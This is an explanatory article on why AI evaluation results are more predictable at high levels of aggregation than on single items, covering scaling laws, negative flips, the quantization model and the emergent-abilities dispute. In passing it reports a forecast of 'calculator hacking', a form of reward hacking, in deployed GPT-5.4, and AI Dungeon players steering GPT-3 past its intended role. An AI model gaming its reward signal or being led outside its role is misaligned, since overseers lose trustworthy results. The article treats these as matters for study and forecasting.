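# Aggregation level and predictability in AI evaluation results

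## What is being predicted, and at what level?

AI evaluations test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Their results come at several levels of aggregation. The highest level is a single number for the whole model, such as its average error in predicting text or its average score on a large exam. The lowest is one answer to one question. How well researchers can forecast a result depends on its level. As developers built larger language models, the top-level numbers often followed smooth curves that researchers could extend to forecast later results. Scores on particular tasks and questions changed less regularly. Some harmful outputs are so rare that a test of a few thousand questions will probably contain none of them, though a released model that answers billions of requests may produce them every day.

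### From a whole corpus to a single answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large corpus of text. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2; at one quarter, the loss would be about 1.39. Some researchers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which would be 2 and 4 in these two cases. Each measure can be calculated from the other, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats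 them as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems or giving helpful answers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Two models can therefore have the same loss and very different abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, who credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Abilities also differ at equal loss among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that an index of benchmark scores rises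 about half as fast among models of equal perplexity as among the best open-weight models overall, but doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models. Still, even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much of the benchmark score unpredicted.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions, or items. A metric is the rule that turns an answer into a score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The choice of metric can determine what the evaluator sees. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of following instructions. The successor scored 3.9 percentage points lower under a strict reading of the required format and 0.04 points lower under a loose one.

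Software generates a model's answer by drawing tokens one at a time from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer each time. At higher temperatures the answers vary, so a model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its single-attempt success rate (pass@1) is the probability that it solves the item in one sampled attempt.

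These terms describe five levels. The broadest is loss over a corpus. The second is the benchmark average, which is the mean score over many items or many tasks. The third is the task, a set of items of one kind that evaluators score together. The fourth is the single item with its success rate, and the fifth is the single sampled output, which is right or wrong, harmful or harmless. The same result can be an aggregate in one comparison and a component in another. For example, a school mathematics benchmark covers a small part of what the loss covers, but it is also an average over a thousand separate problems.

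Models with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their individual results are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an expected performance of 62.5%. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can judge in advance whether to trust it. Another's depends almost entirely on fog. For two more, a good forecast requires both facts, and for the remaining two, a simple formula predicts poorly even with both.

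### A steady average over unsteady items

The following invented example has three successive models and five items, with one answer per item.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | wrong | right |
| Item 2 | right | right | wrong |
| Item 3 | wrong | right | right |
| Item 4 | wrong | right | right |
| Item 5 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 80% |

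The average in the bottom row rises by 20 points at each step, so anyone who saw the first two averages could have guessed the third. The results on individual items, in the rows above, do not rise as steadily. Model B gains items 3 and 4 but loses item 1. Model C regains item 1 and gains item 5 but loses item 2, which both earlier models had answered correctly. For a customer whose work resembles item 2, the model with the highest average would be the worst of the three.

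A negative flip is an item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives examples from an update of the open-weight model Qwen. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older version chose the blue whale, which is the answer in the benchmark's key, but the newer version chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu set the temperature to 0, so the flips were not caused by random sampling.

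With ordinary sampling, a single changed answer may be due to chance. Because GPT-5.4 and the two models after it do not accept a temperature setting, Xu and Wu ran every item 50 times on each model. On 500 items from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level knowledge, GPT-5.4 averaged 63.4%, GPT-5.5 65.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67.1%. Xu and Wu counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 41 items improved and 25 worsened. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 improved and 22 worsened. The same procedure flagged no items when they shuffled the model labels at random, so noise is an unlikely explanation for these changes.

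The shares may be higher here than on most benchmarks, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which many items had success rates well away from 0 and 100%. Several popular benchmarks did not meet this criterion. Most items, 77% to 80%, also stayed practically the same at each upgrade. But the net gain of one or two points was the difference between much larger gains and losses.

### Larger models, more attempts, more queries

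Evaluators extend their results in three directions, and it is easy to take a forecast in one direction for a forecast in another.

Extrapolation to larger models means predicting how a model that does not exist yet will score on the same test. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a scaling law (a curve that relates loss or score to training compute, model size or data) and read off the value for a bigger one. A scaling law differs from a trend over calendar time, in which spending, data and training methods all change at once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fitted a line with one bend to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier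 line would have missed this sevenfold acceleration, even though loss has a reputation as the most predictable quantity.

Extrapolating to more attempts means predicting how likely the same model is to succeed on the same item if it can try more times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at an item succeeds. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the same model has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts.

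Extrapolation to more queries also keeps the model fixed but adds new inputs. A query is one input sent to a model, in a test or in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Some of those deployment queries may be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled output to that query shows the behaviour in question.

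Sampling each query more times cannot replace testing more queries, as a made-up case shows. Suppose one in every 100,000 responses overall is harmful. Every query might carry the same tiny risk, or one query in 100,000 might produce the harm every time and the rest never. Either way, a million different queries answered once each in deployment would yield about ten harmful outputs. Now suppose a tester samples 1,000 queries 100 times each. If the risk is uniform, the tester has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If a few queries carry all the risk, the test set has only a 1% chance of including one of them, and in the other 99% of cases further sampling of the same queries would never reveal the harm.

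### Scoring a forecast

Let f be the forecast rate and r the rate that evaluators later observe. The absolute error is |f − r|. The log error is |log₁₀ f − log₁₀ r|, so a log error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The multiplicative error is the larger of f/r and r/f.

Absolute error usually works well for benchmark scores. If a forecaster expects 60% and the model scores 65%, the absolute error is 0.05 and the multiplicative error is only 1.08. For rare events, the absolute error can be tiny even when the multiplicative error is large. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often OpenAI models would misbehave after release by having them answer recorded conversations from an earlier model's users. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", a form of reward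 hacking, in which a model games the signal that rewards it in training. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The absolute error is 0.000335, about 150 times smaller than in the benchmark example, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 21, a log error of 1.3. Over a million responses, that is the difference between 17 cases and 352. A forecast of zero would have had almost the same absolute error, 0.000352.

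Log error can also make large misses look small when the true probability is high. A forecast of 50% for something that always happens has a log error of just 0.3, so Jones and colleagues report both measures. They also count underestimates separately, because neither measure shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecast that is ten times too low falsely reassures a developer, while one that is ten times too high mostly wastes effort.

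Rates of zero are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm. Williams and colleagues replace a count of K cases in N responses by (K + ½)/(N + 1) before they take ratios. Zero cases in 100,000 responses then becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000, while zero in 1,000 becomes about 50 per 100,000. For a behaviour that nobody has seen, the multiplicative error therefore depends partly on how many responses the evaluators sampled.

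At the lowest level, a forecast is compared with a single outcome rather than a rate. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is recorded as 1 or 0. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this exactly still averages a Brier score of 0.21 instead of a perfect 0. Similarly, the next sampled output can be uncertain even when the success rate on an item is known precisely.

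### The puzzle as it looked in 2022

In an early and influential paper from Anthropic, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that large models combined a predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. For the loss, they could point to scaling laws, in which loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as computing power, data and model size grew by several orders of magnitude. They thought this predictability made large models a safer investment and so sped up development, while the unpredictability left developers unable to foresee what they would be releasing.

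Their evidence for abrupt capabilities came from three model families. Every version of OpenAI's GPT-3 under 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher under 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Among Google models that write computer programs, doubling model size raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%, after the previous hundredfold increase in size had changed it very little.

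These examples differ more than they appear to. MMLU averages scores over dozens of subjects, so the Gopher example is a jump in a benchmark average. It also compares two models, one more than forty times the size of the other, and two points so far apart cannot show whether the score rose suddenly or gradually between them.

Other examples concerned abilities that nobody had thought to look for. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues tested a use they considered wrong, predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. With race in the prompt, it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders 2.21 times as often as white ones; the ratio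 for COMPAS was 1.92. Accuracy rose with model size without a sudden jump. It was surprising that a general text predictor could do the task at all, and no curve for an existing benchmark would have shown that it could.

When asked to say something offensive, an assistant built on the same 52-billion-parameter model listed offences by other AI systems and got the details wrong. The toxicity of generated text increased smoothly with model size, so a harmful property could follow a regular trend even as the loss improved.

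Ganguli and colleagues had the impression, which they called anecdotal, that abilities jumped suddenly in a minority of tasks but that such jumps were not especially rare. They asked for systematic work on how often jumps happen and whether anything gives warning of them. They suggested briefly that jumps could coexist with a smooth loss because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts. Performance on that task can change quickly while the overall loss does not, much as daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

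## Why can an average move smoothly when its parts jump?

An average can be steadier than its parts for two reasons. Random errors on different items partly cancel, so a fixed model's score barely changes when evaluators repeat a large test. And when items change from fail to pass at different model sizes, each change moves the average only slightly, so the score can rise smoothly as models grow. Both effects weaken when the items have something in common.

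### Noise that cancels and noise that does not

Suppose a benchmark has n items, and the score on each item varies by chance with standard deviation s. Let r be the correlation between the scores on any two items, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The variance of the total score is then n·s² for the items themselves plus r·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of items. Dividing by n² gives

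variance of the mean = s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

and the standard error is the square root of this. An item that a model solves half the time has s = 0.5, the largest value possible for a right-or-wrong score. With 1,000 such items and r = 0, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Each item swings between 0 and 100%, but the average stays within about 3 points of its expected value in 95% of runs. With r = 0.05, the standard error is 11.3 points.

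A correlation of 0.05 is too small to notice in a pair of items, but it matters because the first term in the brackets does not shrink as n grows. Enlarging the benchmark from 1,000 to 10,000 items would cut the standard error from 1.6 to 0.5 points if the errors were independent, but only from 11.3 to 11.2 points if r = 0.05. At that correlation, 1,000 items carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

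Sampling randomness is independent across items, so r is close to zero when evaluators rerun the same model on the same prompts. In Xu and Wu's test of 500 items with 50 runs each, sampling noise adds at most about 0.3 points to the standard error of each average. Errors become correlated when one cause affects many items, such as a change in prompt wording, a fault in the grading software or the random seed of a training run. The strict reading of the answer format that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score is one such cause, and adding more items with the same format rule would not have averaged out its effect. A standard error that assumes independent items can therefore be far too small for a forecast about a new model, even if it is right for a rerun of the old one.

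### Items that change at different scales

Cancellation explains why an average stays stable, but not why it rises steadily. To explain the rise, suppose there is no noise and each item has a threshold of training compute, below which models always fail the item and above which they always pass it. The average score at a given amount of compute is then the share of items whose thresholds lie below that amount. As compute increases, the average follows the cumulative distribution of the thresholds.

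The table shows two invented benchmarks of 1,000 items each, with training compute measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). On the first benchmark, the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOP. On the second, 100 thresholds are spread the same way, and the other 900 lie between 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Average, thresholds spread out | Average, thresholds clustered |
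|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 20% | 2% |
| 10²² | 40% | 4% |
| 10²³ | 60% | 6% |
| 2 × 10²³ | 66% | 97% |
| 10²⁴ | 80% | 98% |
| 10²⁵ | 100% | 100% |

Every item on both benchmarks jumps from 0 to 100% in one step. On the first, the average still rises by 6 points with each doubling of compute. On the second, someone who had seen the results up to 10²³ FLOP would expect a score just under 7% after the next doubling, but the model would score 97%.

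Items that share a requirement are likely to have similar thresholds. Three-digit addition problems all call for much the same procedure, which could explain GPT-3's sudden improvement on them, although the choice of metric can also produce such a jump. An exam that covers dozens of subjects mixes many requirements, and the loss over a corpus mixes far more, so the thresholds in both are likely to be more spread out. This is a more precise version of the suggestion by Ganguli and colleagues that performance on a single task can change quickly without disturbing the smooth trend in the loss.

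### The quantization model

Spread-out thresholds make a curve smooth, but they do not determine its shape. Measured losses tend to follow a power law, in which each doubling of model size removes the same percentage of the loss that remains above some floor. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for that shape. (The name refers to the quanta of physics and has nothing to do with the practice of storing a model's numbers at lower precision.)

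The model makes three assumptions. First, predicting text requires many discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Second, networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. Third, frequency of use follows a power law, so the k-th most frequently used quantum is needed for a share p_k = c·k^−(a+1) of all predictions, where a is a positive number and c makes the shares add up to 1.

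Now suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one skill. Its loss is u if the network lacks that skill and a lower value, v, if the network has it. After the network has learned the first n skills, the average loss is

L(n) = v + (u − v) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that still need a missing skill. For large n, it is close to the integral of c·k^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which equals (c/a)·n^−a. The loss above the floor v is therefore proportional to n^−a, a power law.

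With a = 1, for example, 5.8% of predictions need a missing skill after the network has learned 10 skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. The curve is a staircase whose steps soon become too small to see. Each new skill removes about a/n of the remaining excess loss, which is 0.1% by the thousandth skill when a = 1. On the few predictions that need the new skill, however, the loss drops all the way from u to v.

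To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned is then proportional to model size N, and the excess loss is proportional to N^−a. For data, they assume that a network must see some minimum number of relevant examples to learn a skill. A training set of D examples then teaches a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), more slowly than with N. This version treats either parameters or data as the limit, but in practice developers can trade one against the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) starts from the same picture and proposes a joint formula in which model size and the amount of unique text together limit the number of skills. The formula interpolates smoothly between the two limits, but the derivation does not uniquely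 determine it.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input named one subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The three bits differed between subtasks, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. As the researchers added parameters, data or training steps, the average loss fell roughly along the predicted power laws, while the loss on single subtasks stayed flat and then collapsed, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least. The data satisfied the assumptions by design, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether language has the same structure. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result mathematically in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*,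 for a small network that learns to imitate another. The first network learns the second's neurons abruptly, one after another, and the many transitions add up to a smooth power law.

The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, an open family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. The average loss of the first six followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters. The largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory implies for predictions that depend on a single skill. On most tokens, it improved at several sizes. This would fit the theory if those predictions draw on several skills, but it would also fit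 the simpler view that learning is gradual. Some of the sharp drops may also be noise, because there was only one training run per model size.

They then tried to find the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense. In one, for instance, each token continued a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall off with rank as a power law with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The agreement is loose, because the measurement fits any value of a from about 0.04 to 0.44. The grouping also assumed one skill per token, which they considered unrealistic. They thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything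 a model learns is discrete.

### Splitting the loss into groups of examples

Later researchers looked for the jumps more directly by following separate tokens or groups of examples through training. In the largest study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss over training. The loss on a typical token stayed high at first, dropped over a fairly short interval and then levelled off. The middle of the drop is the token's learning time.

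Drops on different tokens had much the same shape and differed mainly in timing. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later, roughly following a power law. These learning times serve as the thresholds in the threshold argument, but they were measured rather than assumed. Wang and colleagues then replaced each token's drop with the average drop, placed at that token's learning time, and added these up. The sum closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell, whether they varied the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model.

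A controlled experiment supports the claim that the distribution of learning times determines the shape of the loss curve. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model mastered the short expressions first and the long ones last, and the overall loss fell in nearly a straight line rather than following a power law. In another experiment, at each stage of training, they gave more weight to samples with many tokens that a reference model had learned in the next stage. The validation loss then fell 11% faster.

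An S-curve has only one main drop, so the fit cannot show how many tokens improve in several stages. Wang and colleagues also reconstructed the overall loss from learning times measured after the training runs, so the method explains a smooth curve but does not predict when the loss on a given token will drop.

Grouping examples by their loss alone can also miss changes, because one example may depend on several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss by example and also splits each change in an example's loss into contributions from different directions in which the model's parameters were moving. The paper tests this on a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers. When the output digits were grouped by plain loss curves, the groups reflected the digit's position (ones, tens and so on)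 but not whether the sum involved carrying a 1. The group richest in carries contained only 51% of them. With the loss split by direction, one group consisted of 97% carries.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted groups whose sharpest change began after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already flattened. They found none using plain loss curves, but 35.5% of groups qualified when they split the loss by direction. Even a gentle curve has a sharpest point, so this figure is better evidence that learning continued without showing in the overall loss than that it was abrupt. The method requires frequent snapshots of the model and a lot of computation, and the largest model they tried had 40 million parameters.

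On that larger model, trained on Wikipedia, some groups moved in opposite directions. One parameter direction lowered the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them (as in "Paris, the capital of France") while raising it on similar-looking phrases such as items in a list, or the reverse. The decreases were generally larger than the increases, and an average would show only the net change. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) makes a related point about grammar tests. A model that learns to match each verb to the nearest noun will do better on "the key to the cabinet is" and worse on "the key to the cabinets is", so the total score may hardly change. Separating the test sentences by type makes such phases of training visible.

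If skills depend on one another, their thresholds do too. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, studied this with parity tasks like those in the original quantization paper. With 64 separate tasks, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on the median task. They then built 32 tasks that each combined a private part with a part shared by all. On one task they singled out, the loss fell in two steps, first when the network learned the private part and again when it learned the shared part. Learning a shared part could complete many tasks at nearly the same time and so make the average jump. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language.

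Some evidence of dependence does come from ordinary language models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 91 simple tasks. Of these tasks, 38 combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The combined tasks usually reached a fixed accuracy level after their components did. Models also reached that level on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Measuring each task against the model's own best score on it removed this similarity. The study recorded when accuracy reached a given level, not how steeply it rose, so it provides evidence about the order of learning but little about jumps.

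### Smooth scaling without discrete skills

Several other theories produce smooth power laws without any list of skills that switch on one at a time. The first starts from the fact that language models represent words and concepts as vectors, and have to fit in many more of these than their width (the number of internal dimensions) allows without overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy model. When the model stored only the most common features and ignored the rest, the loss equalled the total frequency of the missing features, much as in the quantization model, and followed a power law only if the frequencies did. When it stored all the features with some overlap, the loss came from interference between them, which fell in proportion to 1/width for a wide range of frequency distributions. In this case, a wider model represents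 every feature a little better, and no item needs to flip.

In a fit to four open families of real models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. However, the toy model leaves out most of what a language model does, and the theory does not cover the effects of more data or longer training.

A second theory, from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, starts from two measured properties of a corpus. The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. When a model sees the n tokens before the next one, its uncertainty about that token exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks roughly as n^−γ. A model can use a correlation only if it has enough data to distinguish it from chance. Chance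 fluctuations in P training tokens shrink as P^(−1/2), so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the second relation gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

The formula has no parameters fitted to the loss curve, and it agreed well with the measured curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. It doesn't assume discrete skills, but it contains thresholds, because each distance becomes useful only after its own minimum amount of data. The curve is again smooth because those thresholds are spread out.

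The third challenge is to the assumption that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) generated sequences by random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. Nothing in these sequences follows a power law. Small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) trained to predict the next point still showed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Part of the explanation may be that noise cancels out, this time in the training data. A program that simply counted how often each point follows another would estimate better as the counts grew, and its excess loss would fall as 1/D without the program acquiring any skill abruptly.

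These results don't contradict the drops that Wang and colleagues observed on single tokens, but they do mean that a smooth power law is not in itself evidence of hidden jumps. Researchers can only find out whether the parts jump by measuring them.

### One curve, many histories

The same problem arises with benchmark scores. The steadily rising column in the table above came from 1,000 items that each flipped once. A benchmark of 1,000 identical items would produce the same column if the success rate on every item rose by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²³ FLOP, the average would be 60% in both cases, and forecasts based on the average would also be the same. In the first case, the model would solve 600 items every time and 400 never, so a user would gain nothing by trying again. In the second, it would solve every item 60% of the time, so trying again would help a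 great deal. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart only by running each item several times and keeping the separate results.

Even when every item is strictly right or wrong, an average score doesn't determine which items a model got right. In the five-item example in the previous section, three successive models scored 40%, 60% and 80%. There are 10 ways to get two items right out of five, 10 ways to get three right and 5 ways to get four right, so 500 different sequences of results fit those scores. In only 60 of them does each model get right every item that the previous model did. In the other 440, at least one model fails an item that its predecessor got right. On a more realistic test of 1,000 items, more than 10²⁹⁰ different sets of correct answers give a score of 60%.

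## Why is success on a single task harder to forecast than loss?

Loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the correct text. A task score also depends on the other answers the model might give, on how the evaluator marks partly correct answers and, for some tasks, on the random seed of the training run. A score can therefore stall, jump or fall while the loss improves steadily.

### From log probability to a mark

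Multiple-choice tests are useful for studying this because software can score them without sampling an answer. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed choices and marks the item right if the correct choice has the highest. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) split this calculation into steps in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* and checked how closely the result still followed training compute after each step.

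Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives to answer x as the continuation of the question, out of every text it could produce. Call the correct answer c and the wrong ones w₁, w₂ and so on. The calculation starts from log P(c), which is the loss on the correct answer with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives P(c). The software then discards everything except the listed choices and works out the correct answer's share of what remains:

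S(c) = P(c) / [P(c) + P(w₁) + P(w₂) + …]

Finally, accuracy is 1 if S(c) is larger than the share of every wrong answer, and 0 otherwise.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They included snapshots saved during training, so the families covered many amounts of compute. For every item, they calculated the correlation between compute and score across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means more compute always brought a higher score.

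On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was log P(c). Exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations for P(c) were the same. When the calculation included only the listed choices, only about 40% of items were still above 0.75, and converting the scores to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The steps ranked in the same order for 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, depending on the type of correlation.

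The correlation measure itself accounts for part of the last decline. Suppose the models are ordered by compute and an item flips once, from wrong to right, after a fraction t of them. With many models, its rank correlation with compute is √(3t(1 − t)). This is never more than 0.87, and it is below 0.75 if the flip comes in the first or last quarter of the models, even though a single flip is as regular as a right-or-wrong result can be. This problem does not affect the fall from 90% to 40%, because S(c) is continuous.

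### What the wrong answers do

Predictability falls when the formula includes the wrong answers. In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer one question with two choices.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Probability of all other text | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
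| Loss on the correct answer | 2.81 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Correct answer's share of the two | 60% | 40% | 69% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss improves at every step. But from the small model to the medium one, the wrong answer gains more probability than the correct one, so accuracy drops from 1 to 0. Both answers can gain probability because the small model gives 90% of its probability to text that is not one of the choices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that correct and incorrect choices usually gained probability together as compute increased, but among items with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude.

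A model gets an item right once it ranks the correct answer above the strongest wrong one. This is a threshold like those in the previous section, except that an item can cross it more than once as models improve. That is one way a better model can fail an item that a weaker model got right, even without sampling noise.

Such reversals need not cancel out over a large test. Suppose every item has four choices and the model always gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. If the three wrong answers split the other 60% evenly, the model gets every item right. If one wrong answer has 50% and the other two have 5% each, it gets every item wrong. The average probability is 40% for correct answers and 20% for wrong ones in both cases, but the test score falls from 100% to 0%. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires more than the average probability of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues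 suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong choice on each item, but they leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extending the results of smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps in performance came mainly from the choice of metric.

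Suppose an answer of L tokens scores 1 only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The expected score rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. On a test with 100 items, the first of these scores would probably show up as zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

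Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance appeared to jump when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. When they enlarged the test set, even the small models scored above chance on whole answers. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 tasks on which earlier researchers had labelled many abilities emergent. More than 92% of these cases involved one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score instead.

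The same reasoning makes GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, from under 1% to 8% and then 80%, look less abrupt. If an answer has three digits and each is right independently, the accuracy per digit would be under 22%, then 43%, then 93%, which is still a large gain between the last two models. But accuracy on the whole answer may be the relevant metric, because someone who needs the correct sum needs all the digits.

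A smoother metric is not necessarily easier to forecast. For a multiple-choice item, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the shares of all the choices. In the two-choice example above, it would go from 0.32 to 0.72 and then to 0.20 (lower is better). Although it has no cut-off, it gets worse and then recovers, just as accuracy does. In the 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing from S(c) to the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations with compute, which were already low. The Brier score uses the same shares, so the wrong answers still affect it.

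Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls to a threshold, whatever metric is used to score them. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and compared scores on 12 datasets with pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with equal loss scored about the same, regardless of size. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (the MMLU exam, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in each language), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

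Du and colleagues then used continuous metrics to repeat the comparison on the two exams. The probability of the correct choice also began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a predictor gets by assigning 25% to each of four choices. So an improving Brier score can mean that a model has become less confident in wrong answers without learning anything about the right ones.

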